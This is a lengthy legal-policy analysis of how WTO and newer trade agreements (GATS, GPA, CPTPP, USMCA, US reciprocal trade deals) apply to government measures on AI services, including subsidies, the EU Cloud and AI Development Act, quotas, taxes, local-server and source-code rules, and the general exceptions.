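How far national treatment protects foreign suppliers depends on who receives the subsidy. Suppose country A gives small businesses a $20 monthly voucher that they can spend only on AI bookkeeping from a domestic company. If domestic and foreign services both cost $40 a month, customers with the voucher pay $20 for the domestic one and $40 for the foreign one. The voucher would breach the national-treatment promise because it goes to customers in country A and discriminates by the origin of what they buy.

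Now suppose country A pays the $20 directly to AI companies located in its territory, and they lower their prices by the same amount. The effect on the customer is the same, but country A has a much better defence. Under the guidelines, national treatment does not require a member to offer a subsidy to a supplier located in another member's territory. Country A would need to extend the subsidy to foreign-owned companies that had set up locally only if it had also promised national treatment for mode 3.

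A panel could reject this distinction, because the guidelines are not a legal interpretation of the treaty and the GATS, unlike the GATT, has no clause that expressly lets governments subsidise only domestic producers. A government that wants to support domestic AI would still be safer paying the companies than paying their customers.

WTO members' schedules often give them even more freedom over subsidies. The European Union, for example, reserves the right in its schedule to give subsidies only to companies established in its territory, and it makes no commitment on subsidies for research and development. Much public support for AI could fall under one of these reservations.

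Chen is right about subsidised exports. Suppose country B pays an AI bookkeeping company $30 per foreign client, and the company cuts its price in country A from $40 to $10. If the product were a good, country A could charge an extra duty to offset the subsidy once it had shown that the imports injured its industry. The GATS has no such procedure, and a special duty on the foreign service would breach country A's national-treatment commitment. Country A could do little except ask country B for consultations.

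### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would use public purchasing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. According to the Commission, three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

The bill would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, which build on one another. The table lists the main criteria.

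| Level | Main conditions | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an establishment in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customer data there, unless the buyer asks otherwise | Yes, unless its home country requires early reports of software flaws to the authorities | The provider itself |
| 2 | Staff and subcontractors are in the EU too, and foreign-operated AI may not train on data from the use of the service | Yes, if safeguards keep foreign states and owners from reading customers' data or disrupting the service | An independent auditor |
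| 3 | Staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | An independent auditor |
| 4 | No foreign state or company has effective control over the software | No | An independent auditor |

A company that serves Europe from Toronto, with no European office or servers, would fail even level 1. If it opened a subsidiary and rented servers in the European Union, it could reach level 1 and perhaps level 2. The Commission would have to approve Canada before the company could reach level 3.

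Approval depends on six conditions. Among other things, the country must have adequate data protection under EU law and must not be able to force a provider to interrupt its service. It must also keep its market open to European cloud services and give them equivalent access to its public contracts.

The level a public body needs would depend on whether its activities help to preserve "public order". Every two years, each member state would identify the public activities that use cloud services and serve this purpose, in fields such as energy, health, policing and defence. It would assign each one level 2, 3 or 4, and the Commission could overrule a choice it found inadequate. All other public bodies would have to use level 1 services. A body could depart from these rules in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service met its needs or if compliance would be disproportionately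 expensive.

The levels apply to cloud services, which include applications that customers use online, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains. An AI bookkeeping service that a public body subscribes to might therefore need a level too.

Under a separate rule for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public buyers would have to give bidders credit for contributing to a European cloud and AI industry, for instance by using European software or hardware. The bill suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and states that these points should not decide the contract, but they could in a close contest. If a European bidder earned all 15 points and a Canadian bidder earned none, the Canadian bidder would have to lead by more than 15 points on the remaining 105 to win.

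The bill also provides for subsidies. The European Union would match the computing time that member states give to certain frontier AI projects, which must involve organisations from across the Union. The reservations in the Union's GATS schedule would probably cover this support.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the bill before it becomes law. The European Parliamentary Research Service still listed it as in progress on 18 November 2026. Members of the European Parliament want the bill to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European technology companies grow, according to *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (Euronews, 2026). *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) expects the assurance levels to be one of the main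 disputes between the Parliament and the Council.

### The bill and the EU's procurement commitments

Article XIII of the GATS protects the bill's purchasing rules, so any challenge to them would rest mainly on the GPA. The European Union's GPA lists include computer services and the ministries of its member states, with some exceptions for particular parties. The agreement will therefore usually cover a large cloud contract for a ministry.

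Several parts of the bill conflict with the GPA's basic rules. Level 1 would exclude a Canadian company that has no European establishment. Levels 3 and 4 would also exclude foreign-controlled companies established in Europe, although the GPA forbids treating suppliers worse because they are foreign-owned. The approval procedure for level 3 does not solve this problem, because the GPA requires equal treatment "immediately and unconditionally", so a party's suppliers should not have to wait for the Commission to approve their country. The points for European technology also look like the rewards for domestic content that the GPA prohibits.

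The European Commission relies on the GPA's exception for measures necessary to protect public order. Its argument is strongest for levels 2 to 4, because a member state would have examined the activity and linked it to public order. A police database that a foreign government could read or switch off is a serious risk. The European Union would still have to show that excluding foreign-controlled companies was necessary when level 2 safeguards were available.

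The exception is hard to apply to level 1, which covers activities that member states have not linked to public order. The Commission argues that the whole public sector needs basic protection against foreign access to data and interruptions of service. That might justify some rules on where data is kept, but it is harder to see how a town library's booking system threatens public order. The points for European technology are even harder to defend because their stated purpose is to develop a European industry. The mildest parts of the bill may therefore be the most open to challenge under the GPA.

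Giving points for European-made hardware could also breach the GATT. Under the reasoning in *Canada–Renewable Energy*, the exemption for government purchases might not apply, because the public body is buying a cloud service rather than the servers. The Appellate Body left open whether the exemption can extend to inputs, so the European Union could argue that it does. China could bring this claim even though it has not joined the GPA, but it would have little basis for objecting if Chinese cloud services were excluded from public contracts.

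Public bodies could also share cloud capacity with one another instead of buying it. The bill would create a "EuroCloud Federation" for this purpose, with no direct private participation and charges limited to cost. The federation would not be commercial, but public bodies might otherwise buy the same capacity from private companies, so it is unclear whether its services would qualify as ones that governments supply without competition.

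### Too protectionist or too weak

CCIA, a technology industry association whose members include Amazon and Google, argues in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) that the bill discriminates against foreign companies. It objects that the bill excludes trusted providers because of their headquarters and corporate structure, and calls levels 3 and 4 "closed-market requirements". It also says the conditions for approving a foreign country are impossible to meet and that no major technology-producing country satisfies them, "including the European Union itself". CCIA wants the European Union to replace rules based on origin with technical security criteria.

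In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Kristina Irion (2026) expect the opposite problem. They argue that the bill is "likely to preserve the status quo" because about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1. Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American companies. They also warn that the public-order threshold could keep authorities from demanding higher levels for other activities. In the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), Irion adds that the bill could even prevent public bodies from deliberately choosing a European alternative.

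The two criticisms are mostly about different parts of the bill. CCIA's complaint applies to levels 3 and 4, which the Commission expects only 10% of uses to need, according to the University of Amsterdam. Irion's applies to the other 90%, where American companies could keep much of their business by setting up in Europe and adding safeguards. CCIA overstates its case when it suggests that foreign providers would be excluded by default, since the first two levels are open to them.

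CCIA has the stronger legal argument, however. The GPA has no exception for discrimination that affects only a small share of contracts, so levels 3 and 4 need a justification even if few public bodies use them. Irion's proposal to allow higher levels beyond public-order activities would do more to reduce dependence on American companies, but it would weaken the European Union's main legal defence.

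### Country A's buy-domestic rule

If country A has not joined the GPA, Article XIII makes its purchasing rule lawful despite its full commitment on bookkeeping. Country B could object only in marginal cases, such as if a public body used the bookkeeping to supply services it sold commercially.

If both countries have joined the GPA, the result depends on the contract's value and on whether country A has listed the buyer and the service. A school that pays $40 a month spends $480 a year, far below any minimum value at which the GPA applies. But if the education ministry bought subscriptions for 5,000 schools, the contract would be worth $2.4 million a year. If country A had listed the ministry and bookkeeping services, it could not reserve that contract for companies based in its territory. It also could not split the contract into 5,000 small ones to avoid the rules.

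If country A extended the rule to private buyers, every business that wanted AI bookkeeping would have to get it from a company based in country A. The government would no longer be the buyer, so Article XIII would not apply. The rule would reduce AI bookkeeping from abroad to zero, which would most likely breach market access under the reasoning in *US–Gambling*. It would also breach national treatment, because domestic AI companies could sell to these businesses and foreign ones could not. Country B could prove that breach without comparing AI with human work.

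Country A might reply that the company could open an office there. But Country A's promise covers services supplied from abroad, which should not require a local office, and some newer trade agreements expressly forbid requiring one.

The table adds legal advice, where country A's GATS schedule reads "unbound".

| Who has to buy domestic AI | AI bookkeeping | AI legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies, if country A is outside the GPA | Lawful | Lawful |
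| Public bodies, if both countries are in the GPA and the contract is covered | Breach of the GPA | Breach of the GPA |
| Private businesses | Breach of market access and national treatment | Lawful if it treats all WTO members alike |

The European Union's bill could move in the same direction. Under Article 31, private companies in critical sectors may assess their own dependence on foreign cloud services. The Commission could later make these assessments compulsory in justified cases and specify how companies must reduce the risks. CCIA fears that banks and energy companies might have to drop their foreign providers. GATS Article XIII would not protect such an obligation. Because the European Union made broad GATS commitments on computer services in the 1990s, it would then have to justify the restriction under the agreement's exceptions.

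## What newer trade agreements add

Country A is free to restrict AI legal advice from abroad because its GATS schedule lists legal services as "unbound". It could lose much of that freedom by joining a newer trade agreement. Two of the most detailed are the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Each has one chapter on services supplied across borders and another on digital trade.

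### Lists of closed sectors

A GATS schedule lists the sectors that a state opens. Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, a state opens every service sector except where it lists a reservation. If country A's negotiators forgot about legal services, the country would have promised no access to that sector under the GATS but full access under the CPTPP. The European Union also uses lists of reservations in some agreements, including those with Canada and Japan.

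The change matters most for services that nobody foresaw. An AI system that monitors a company's accounts and renegotiates its supply contracts may not fit any entry in a schedule from the 1990s. Under the CPTPP, the promises apply to it as soon as it goes on sale, unless a reservation covers it.

CPTPP members record their reservations in two annexes. Annex I lists existing laws that conflict with the agreement's promises. A state may keep these laws, but once it relaxes one, it may not tighten it again. Suppose country A lists a law that allows only resident lawyers to draft contracts. If it later lets foreign AI companies draft leases, it cannot reserve that work for resident lawyers again. It is therefore risky for a government that is unsure about AI to relax such a law as an experiment.

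Annex II lists sectors and activities in which a state may introduce new restrictions. Japan used an Annex II reservation to keep its freedom to restrict unforeseen services. The European Union and Canada went further in their 2016 trade agreement, whose main promises do not cover new services that fall outside the 1991 UN classification. That exclusion would not help a government restrict AI bookkeeping or legal advice, because the classification has codes for both.

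The CPTPP also leaves less room to argue that a promise covers only human work. Its *Chapter 14 Electronic Commerce* states that the services rules apply to services "delivered or performed electronically". The GATS rulings on betting and music concerned delivery, but "performed" describes the work itself, which is what AI changes.

### A cap on AI legal advice

Suppose country A lets AI produce at most 30% of the legal contracts that businesses order each year. Under the GATS, country B could not object as long as country A treated all WTO members alike. If both countries belonged to the CPTPP and country A had no relevant reservation, the cap would most likely breach Article 10.5. That article forbids quotas in nearly the same words as GATS Article XVI, so a CPTPP panel would probably look to WTO rulings for guidance.

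The table compares several measures on AI legal advice from abroad.

| Country A's measure | Under the GATS, where legal services are "unbound" | Under the CPTPP, with no reservation |
|---|---|---|
| AI may draft at most 30% of contracts | Lawful | Most likely a breach of market access |
| Suppliers must open a local office | Lawful | Breach of the local-presence rule |
| Suppliers must use local servers | Lawful | Breach, unless a legitimate policy objective requires it |
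| A 10% tax on foreign AI advice only | Lawful | Most likely a breach of national treatment |
| A 10% tax on all AI advice | Lawful | Depends on the comparison with human lawyers and on market shares |

Country A could still adopt the cap if it had reserved legal services in Annex II. An Annex I reservation protects only existing laws, so it would help only if the cap relaxed one that had kept AI out completely.

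Some states also use a reservation to limit their market-access commitments to what they promised under the GATS. In the USMCA, the United States reserved the right to adopt any market-access limit that its GATS schedule allows. If country A had copied this reservation into its CPTPP annex, its cap on legal AI would still be lawful. A list of closed sectors is therefore less demanding than it first appears, and a government has to read the reservations to know what a state has promised.

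National treatment is also somewhat more flexible in the CPTPP. It protects foreign suppliers only "in like circumstances", and a footnote lets a panel consider whether a difference in treatment serves a legitimate public welfare objective. The WTO Appellate Body refused to weigh such reasons when it applied the GATS version. A government that treated AI and human work differently because of a documented problem with AI errors would have a better chance of defending that choice under the CPTPP than under the GATS.

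### Equal treatment of digital products

Article 14.4 of the CPTPP forbids members from treating another member's digital products less favourably than other like digital products. For example, it would prohibit a rule that app stores may offer only domestic chatbots, or a sales tax that applies only to foreign AI models.

The article defines a digital product as a computer programme, text, video, image, sound recording or other digitally encoded product, "produced for commercial sale or distribution", that can be transmitted electronically. Downloaded model weights fit this definition well. A footnote leaves open whether such products are goods or services, so the developer's government would not have to settle that question first.

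Article 14.4 fits AI-delivered services less well than software and media, because the company in country B prepares each set of accounts for one client. The AI system used to prepare the accounts could count as a computer programme, although the client never receives a copy. Country B would do better to rely on the services chapter for bookkeeping and use Article 14.4 for software and media.

Products that do fit are broadly protected, because the rule applies if the product comes from another member's territory or if its "author, performer, producer, developer or owner" is a person of another member. The company that owns an AI system's output can be such a person, though the AI system itself cannot. A Canadian company's AI-translated e-book would therefore be protected even if the servers were in a country outside the CPTPP. If country A taxed AI translations but not human ones, Canada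 could argue that the two kinds of e-book are "like" digital products.

The article does not apply to subsidies, broadcasting or government procurement, so this chapter would not stop country A from reserving its public contracts for domestic AI. The USMCA has a similar rule on digital products. Newer agreements still include such clauses, such as the one between New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates (*Chapter 10 Digital Trade*, published by New Zealand's foreign ministry, MFAT). The European Union leaves them out of its agreements, partly to protect its support for European film and television.

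### Local offices and servers

CPTPP members may not require a foreign supplier to "establish or maintain a representative office or any form of enterprise" before it sells a service from abroad, and Article 15.6 of the USMCA has the same rule. Both rules protect AI companies as service suppliers. If country A made private businesses buy AI bookkeeping only from companies with a local office, country B could invoke the rule directly instead of arguing that the requirement undermines a GATS commitment.

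The call-centre bill in the US Congress is a harder case, because an airline that buys AI support from a company in Toronto could itself employ the people in the United States who take over calls. The Canadian company would then not need an American office.

Article 14.13 of the CPTPP bars a state from requiring a company "to use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition for doing business there. The term covers servers and storage devices for commercial use, including the machines that run an AI model. The article would therefore block a rule that AI bookkeeping for country A's businesses must run on servers in country A. A related article protects transfers of data, such as a shop sending its receipts to an AI system abroad.

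Both articles allow restrictions that pursue a legitimate public policy objective, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or go further than the objective requires. Country A might therefore keep medical records at home to protect patients, but it could hardly justify requiring local servers as a way to create jobs in data centres. The USMCA's article on servers has no such clause, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. The European Union's 2025 digital trade agreement with Singapore also restricts requirements for "the localisation of data". The EU and Canada concluded talks on another digital agreement on 30 October 2026 but still have to sign it, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026).

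Reservations about services can weaken the digital clauses too. Under Article 14.2 of the CPTPP, the rules on digital products, data transfers and servers do not apply to the parts of a measure that a reservation protects. The trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Australia has a similar limit. Australia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates lists the sectors each state opens, and its data and server rules do not apply to restrictions in sectors where a state has made no commitment. A state with no commitment on legal services could therefore require legal AI to run on local servers, despite a clause that seems to forbid it.

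### Source code

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars a state from demanding access to the source code of another member's software as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. Country A could not make every AI bookkeeping company hand over its code before selling to the public. It could still order a company to change code that broke the law, for instance by miscalculating a deduction.

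The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. An AI assistant used by millions of people would probably count as mass-market software, but a system built for one hospital would not. It is less certain whether the clause covers software that a company runs only on its own servers abroad, because customers in country A use the software's results and may not be using the software itself "in its territory".

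An AI model also consists of much more than source code, the instructions that programmers write. A government that asked for weights, training data or test results would probably not be asking for source code. The USMCA clause extends to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", but weights are hard to fit under that wording too. Regulators can learn a great deal about an AI system by testing it, so both clauses leave them more room than first appears.

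The USMCA clause is also broader because it is not limited to mass-market software, but it lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding. The European Union's 2023 agreement with New Zealand gives regulators wider access, letting them examine code before or after a product goes on sale to check whether it complies with the law, including rules against bias.

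### Which promises apply to taxes

The CPTPP's digital-product and national-treatment rules apply to AI taxes only where Article 29.4 allows it. Except as that article provides, "nothing in this Agreement shall apply to taxation measures". The article applies some of the agreement's obligations to taxes, depending on the tax.

The CPTPP's tax article restores national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment and the rule on digital products for taxes other than those on income, capital gains, corporate capital, property and inheritance. These rules apply to a token tax because it is a tax on sales. For income taxes, the article restores equal treatment mainly where the tax relates to buying or consuming particular services or digital products. Tax treaties take priority if they conflict with the CPTPP.

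The article does not restore the rules on quotas, local offices or servers. Suppose country A taxed AI bookkeeping at 5% if the system ran on local servers and at 15% if it ran abroad. Country B could not rely on the server rule, even though the tax would push companies to move their servers to country A. Country B would have to show that the higher rate treats foreign services less favourably, which should be easy if most domestic companies use local servers and most foreign ones do not.

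The CPTPP's exception for tax collection covers new taxes of any kind, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily, whereas the GATS exception covers only direct taxes. The CPTPP exception could therefore help a government that requires foreign AI companies to register for VAT from their first sale but exempts small local sellers, since the foreign companies are harder to audit.

The USMCA's taxation article has a similar structure, which matters for the HIRE Act. A Toronto company selling AI customer support would struggle to find its service in the American GATS schedule. Under the USMCA, Canada would not need an entry, because the services chapter covers customer support unless an American reservation excludes it. The bill's 25% excise is not an income tax, so national treatment should apply to it. The exception for tax collection would not help the United States much, since the excise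 is meant to discourage businesses from buying abroad.

### Promises against digital services taxes

Since 2025 the United States has also sought promises about taxes in "agreements on reciprocal trade", which it negotiated while imposing or threatening tariffs. It signed one with Malaysia on 26 October 2025. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) commits Malaysia not to adopt digital services taxes "or similar taxes" that discriminate against American companies, whether openly or in practice.

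USTR's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, describes Malaysia's commitment as a promise to refrain from digital services taxes. The treaty is narrower, because Malaysia could still adopt a digital services tax that does not discriminate. Cambodia made the same promise, according to RegFollower, a tax news service, and neither country had a digital services tax to repeal. Both also promised not to impose discriminatory value-added taxes. Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* notes that Malaysia has a sales and service tax instead of a VAT, so that promise has little immediate effect there.

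Other articles in the Malaysian agreement could matter as much for AI. Malaysia would have to avoid measures that discriminate against American digital services, although a footnote recognises its right to regulate in the public interest. It also could not require American companies to use or favour a particular technology as a condition of doing business, which would rule out a requirement to run on Malaysian AI. The same article protects "source code, or other proprietary knowledge", and the second phrase could easily include model weights, but the article's exception for regulators lists only source code and algorithms.

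Article 2.7 would give the United States any services commitment that Malaysia has made, or later makes, in a trade agreement with another country. Since Malaysia belongs to the CPTPP, American AI companies could benefit from its CPTPP commitments even though the United States left that agreement's predecessor in 2017. The article excludes commitments to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so it would probably not cover the digital trade agreement that ASEAN signed in November 2026, which Euronews' *ASEAN signs deal to ease digital trade across Southeast Asia* (2026) describes as an attempt to ease selling, payments and data sharing in the region.

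The Malaysian agreement is not in force. It would take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed they had completed their legal procedures, but Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the deal was based. The following month Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, called the agreement "null and void", as Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026) reported. But the risk analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that neither government had formally terminated it.

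Malaysia has not fully abandoned the deal. In July Johari said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). In late November he was still using the agreement's 19% tariff rate as a ceiling in talks he expected to continue into early 2027 (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026). The promise on digital taxes could therefore return in a new agreement.

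US agreements with Indonesia and Thailand are also incomplete. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called Indonesia's agreement "proposed" in October. On 1 December, Indonesia's trade ministry was preparing to implement it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions* (2026). The White House and Thailand's government jointly announced on 17 November that their talks were substantially concluded. Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026) notes that both governments must finish their internal procedures before they can sign.

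### Whether a token tax is a "similar tax"

The Malaysian agreement does not define "digital services taxes" or "similar taxes". The United States could argue that a token tax is similar to a digital services tax because it applies to digital companies' sales regardless of their profits and can apply to a company with no local office. American companies would probably pay much of the tax.

Malaysia could reply that a digital services tax typically applies to a few very large companies' revenue from advertising, online marketplaces and user data. A token tax charged at the point of sale looks more like a sales tax on one product, and the agreement covers value-added taxes in a separate article. A token tax would be closer to a digital services tax if it applied only to sellers above a high revenue threshold.

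The classification of a token tax would rarely decide a dispute. If the tax were not "similar" to a digital services tax, the United States could invoke the promises on value-added taxes or on digital services in general, which also forbid discrimination. It would still have to show that the tax discriminates.

A tax at a single rate on all token sales would not discriminate among AI companies, even if American companies paid most of it. But a worldwide revenue threshold that only American companies exceeded would have a clear discriminatory effect.

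The United States might also compare its AI companies with Malaysian firms that do the same work with human staff. The agreement has no reference to "like" services, no method for making the comparison, and no panel to settle disagreements. If one government thinks the other has broken a promise, it may act under its own law, after consultations when practicable. Malaysia could therefore lose tariff benefits even if its reading of "discriminate" were better.

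### Clauses that mention AI

The CPTPP's digital chapter does not mention AI, but the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, has an article on it. Under that article, the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI. In doing so, they should try to take account of international principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability.

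This is a legal duty, but a weak one. A state that made a genuine effort would comply even if it never adopted a framework, and the article neither requires it to admit foreign AI nor prohibits a cap. Country A could at most cite such a clause as evidence that its trading partners accept AI regulation as a legitimate aim.

A promise to "endeavor" can still create an obligation, as the critical technology publication Bot Populi warns, but a complaining government would have to show that the other state had hardly tried. Clauses that don't mention AI, such as those on quotas and local offices, constrain AI policy far more. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025) recommended adding AI governance to the CPTPP, but the effect would depend on whether members agreed to firm duties or more cooperation.

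### The dispute over room to regulate

Bot Populi argues that barring governments from requiring source code would threaten their ability to hold AI companies accountable. It also objects to rules that guarantee free movement of data, because a government might want to separate a company's data from its computing power to increase competition, and because countries with strong computing infrastructure could use other countries' data to build better models. These arguments concerned drafts of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. The final text contains neither a ban on source-code requirements nor a general guarantee of free data movement.

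Schweitzer, Saccomanno and Saika defend such rules in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and the Next Generation of International Rules* (2024). They argue that AI developers need data from many countries, and that access to foreign cloud services helps smaller companies that cannot afford their own hardware. They report that the number of measures requiring companies to store data within a country more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, to 144. Governments justify these measures on privacy or security grounds, but the three lawyers consider some of them "old-fashioned protectionism".

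American policy has moved between these positions. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting WTO proposals on data flows, local servers and source code that it had long promoted. In 2025 it put versions of the rules on data and source code into its agreement with Malaysia, as obligations mainly on Malaysia.

The critics have a good point about routine audits. If a government wanted to inspect the code of every AI system before release, the USMCA's exception for a "specific" investigation or inspection might not cover it, and the CPTPP has no equivalent exception for mass-market software. The EU–New Zealand agreement allows broader access, which shows that negotiators can fix this problem while still protecting trade secrets. But even under the source-code clauses, governments can test AI systems, make companies report errors and hold them liable for harm. The ban on quotas is a bigger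 risk for a government that wants to protect jobs, because it can apply to every sector the government failed to reserve.

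## Exceptions a state could invoke and ways to withdraw a promise

If country B proved that the 30% cap breaches country A's market-access promise, country A could still keep the cap by showing that an exception covers it. If no exception applies, country A could withdraw the promise, but this takes longer and usually requires offering affected countries other trade concessions in return. The GATS gives country A no general right to suspend the promise for a few years while accountants adjust, although WTO rules on goods allow similar temporary relief from imports.

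### The general exceptions

Article XIV of the GATS, an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, lets a state depart from its GATS obligations for certain listed purposes, which do not include saving jobs.

| Aim in Article XIV | AI measure that might qualify |
|---|---|
| (a) Protecting public morals or maintaining public order | An age limit for AI companions |
| (b) Protecting human, animal or plant life or health | The Illinois rule against therapy by chatbot |
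| (c) Securing compliance with laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety | A duty to check AI-prepared accounts for fraud |
| (d) and (e) Collecting direct taxes and honouring tax treaties | A withholding tax on foreign AI companies |

In *US–Gambling*, the WTO appeals body set out how a panel applies the article. The panel first examines whether the measure serves a listed aim and, for the first three rows of the table, whether it is "necessary" for that aim. If so, it turns to the article's opening words, called the chapeau. These forbid a state to apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries with like conditions, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

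To judge whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs how important the interest is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. The measure need not be indispensable, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely making a contribution. The panel then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternative the complaining government proposes.

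The defending government must show that its measure is necessary, but it doesn't have to rule out every possible alternative. If the complaining government names one, the defending government must explain why that alternative is not "reasonably available". It could show that the alternative would be prohibitively expensive, that it lacks the technical means to carry the alternative out, or that the alternative would give less protection than it has chosen to provide.

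These defences rarely succeed. In *WTO General Exceptions*, a 2022 paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Rangel counted 48 attempts to use the general exceptions for goods and services, of which two succeeded. The American defence in *US–Gambling* passed the necessity test but failed because a law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets.

### Public morals and horse racing in *US–Gambling*

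The United States named five concerns about remote gambling: organized crime, money laundering, fraud, gambling by minors and public health. The panel defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct, and public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests. It accepted that the American laws served to protect both, and found evidence linking remote gambling to each concern except organized crime.

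The panel nevertheless rejected the defence, because the United States had turned down Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The WTO appeals body reversed this finding because negotiations have an uncertain result, so a panel cannot compare them with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative, so the American laws counted as necessary. The appeals body added that the American commitment on gambling had no bearing on necessity, so Country A's full commitment on bookkeeping would not make its defence harder at this stage.

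The panel had also accepted that remote gambling could need stricter rules than casinos because of its volume, speed, international reach, anonymity and low barriers to entry. AI services share several of these features, so a government could cite the ruling to justify treating AI work differently from human work. But the United States had tied the features to specific harms, such as underage gambling, which is harder to prevent on a website than at a casino door. Country A would need to show a comparable harm from AI bookkeeping, such as errors that spread through thousands of accounts before anyone notices them.

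The defence failed under the chapeau because the United States had to show that its ban on remote betting applied to domestic and foreign companies alike, and it had not done so. It had argued that its laws banned remote betting by everyone, but Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appears to let American operators accept bets from other states by telephone or online. The United States replied that this civil statute could not repeal older criminal laws by implication. The panel was not persuaded, and the appeals body let its finding stand. Neither body decided what the act meant in American law.

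Antigua had also complained that American prosecutors left some domestic betting companies alone while they convicted an Antiguan operator. The panel counted this against the United States, but the appeals body reversed that finding because the evidence covered only five companies and did not show how many suppliers there were or why some were not prosecuted. An exemption written into a law weakens a defence much more than a few gaps in enforcement do.

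Country A could easily create such an exemption. Suppose its cap counted filings from AI companies but not those that local accountants prepared with AI software. Country B would argue that country A tolerates the same technology when its own accountants profit from it. Country A would have to justify the difference in terms of the cap's aim, for instance by showing that the accountants check every entry.

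### Whether mass unemployment threatens public order

Country A's most direct defence would be that AI is causing mass unemployment, which endangers public order. A footnote to Article XIV allows this defence only where there is "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests. No panel has decided whether employment is such an interest.

The preamble to the WTO's founding agreement refers to full employment. Chen cites this to show that job losses fall within the organization's concerns, and country A could cite it to show that all members regard employment as important. But Chen also finds it unclear which general exception, if any, could justify a response to job losses from AI.

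Ordinary job losses almost certainly would not qualify for the public order exception. Foreign competition regularly costs some people their jobs, and WTO rules are based on the assumption that most of them will find other work. If every such loss counted as a threat to public order, a promise to open a market would mean little. Unemployment high enough to cause unrest, or to leave the state unable to pay pensions and benefits, might qualify. The European Union also relies on public order to defend its cloud bill, but that argument is easier to make for protecting a police database than for protecting an accountant's job.

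Country A would not have to wait for the unrest to begin, since the footnote covers threats. But it would need better evidence than general forecasts. Chen cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI affects nearly 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies. The estimate counts jobs exposed to AI, including those it may make more productive. The forecasts Chen surveys range from much of the workforce being displaced by 2028 to gradual change over decades.

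Causes are also hard to prove. Many companies don't disclose whether they cut jobs because of AI, which is why New York has begun to ask about it when employers give notice of large layoffs. A government that expects to defend an AI measure should, before it acts, collect data on how many people lost work to AI, how many found other jobs and at what pay, and how much of the change came from a recession or from automation by domestic companies.

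The cap would also have to make a real contribution to public order. Suppose that 10,000 accountants prepare the 550,000 human filings in country A, or 55 each. The cap would return 150,000 filings to people, enough work for about 2,700 more accountants. That is 0.05% of a labour force of five million, so even if the cap worked perfectly, it would hardly change national unemployment.

Country A could reply that the cap is part of a package that also protects translators, call-centre staff and other office workers. In a 2007 ruling on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the appeals body accepted that a complex problem may need several measures that work together. Country A would have to show that the package exists and that the cap contributes to it. If the cap stood alone and protected one profession with an active lobby, it would look less like a plan to preserve public order.

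### Retraining and taxes as alternatives

Country B would propose that country A help the accountants directly, with retraining, income support or subsidies for new jobs. If retraining cost $20,000 a person, a scheme for 2,700 people would cost $54 million. Country A could pay for it from general revenue or from a tax on all bookkeeping at the same rate. Neither source of funding would keep foreign services out or treat them worse than domestic ones.

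A tax on AI alone might also restrict trade less than the cap, because clients could still buy as much AI bookkeeping as they wanted. But the alternative must comply with WTO rules, so Country A's 10% tax would qualify only if it did not breach national treatment.

Country A's defence of the cap would depend heavily on how it defined its aim. If it wanted to prevent the unrest that mass unemployment might cause, income support and retraining could serve that aim at least as well as a cap. If it wanted to keep accountants in accountancy, retraining would not achieve that, so the cap would be easier to defend as necessary. But a panel would be unlikely to regard one profession's survival as a fundamental interest of society, which would make the cap harder to defend as a matter of public order.

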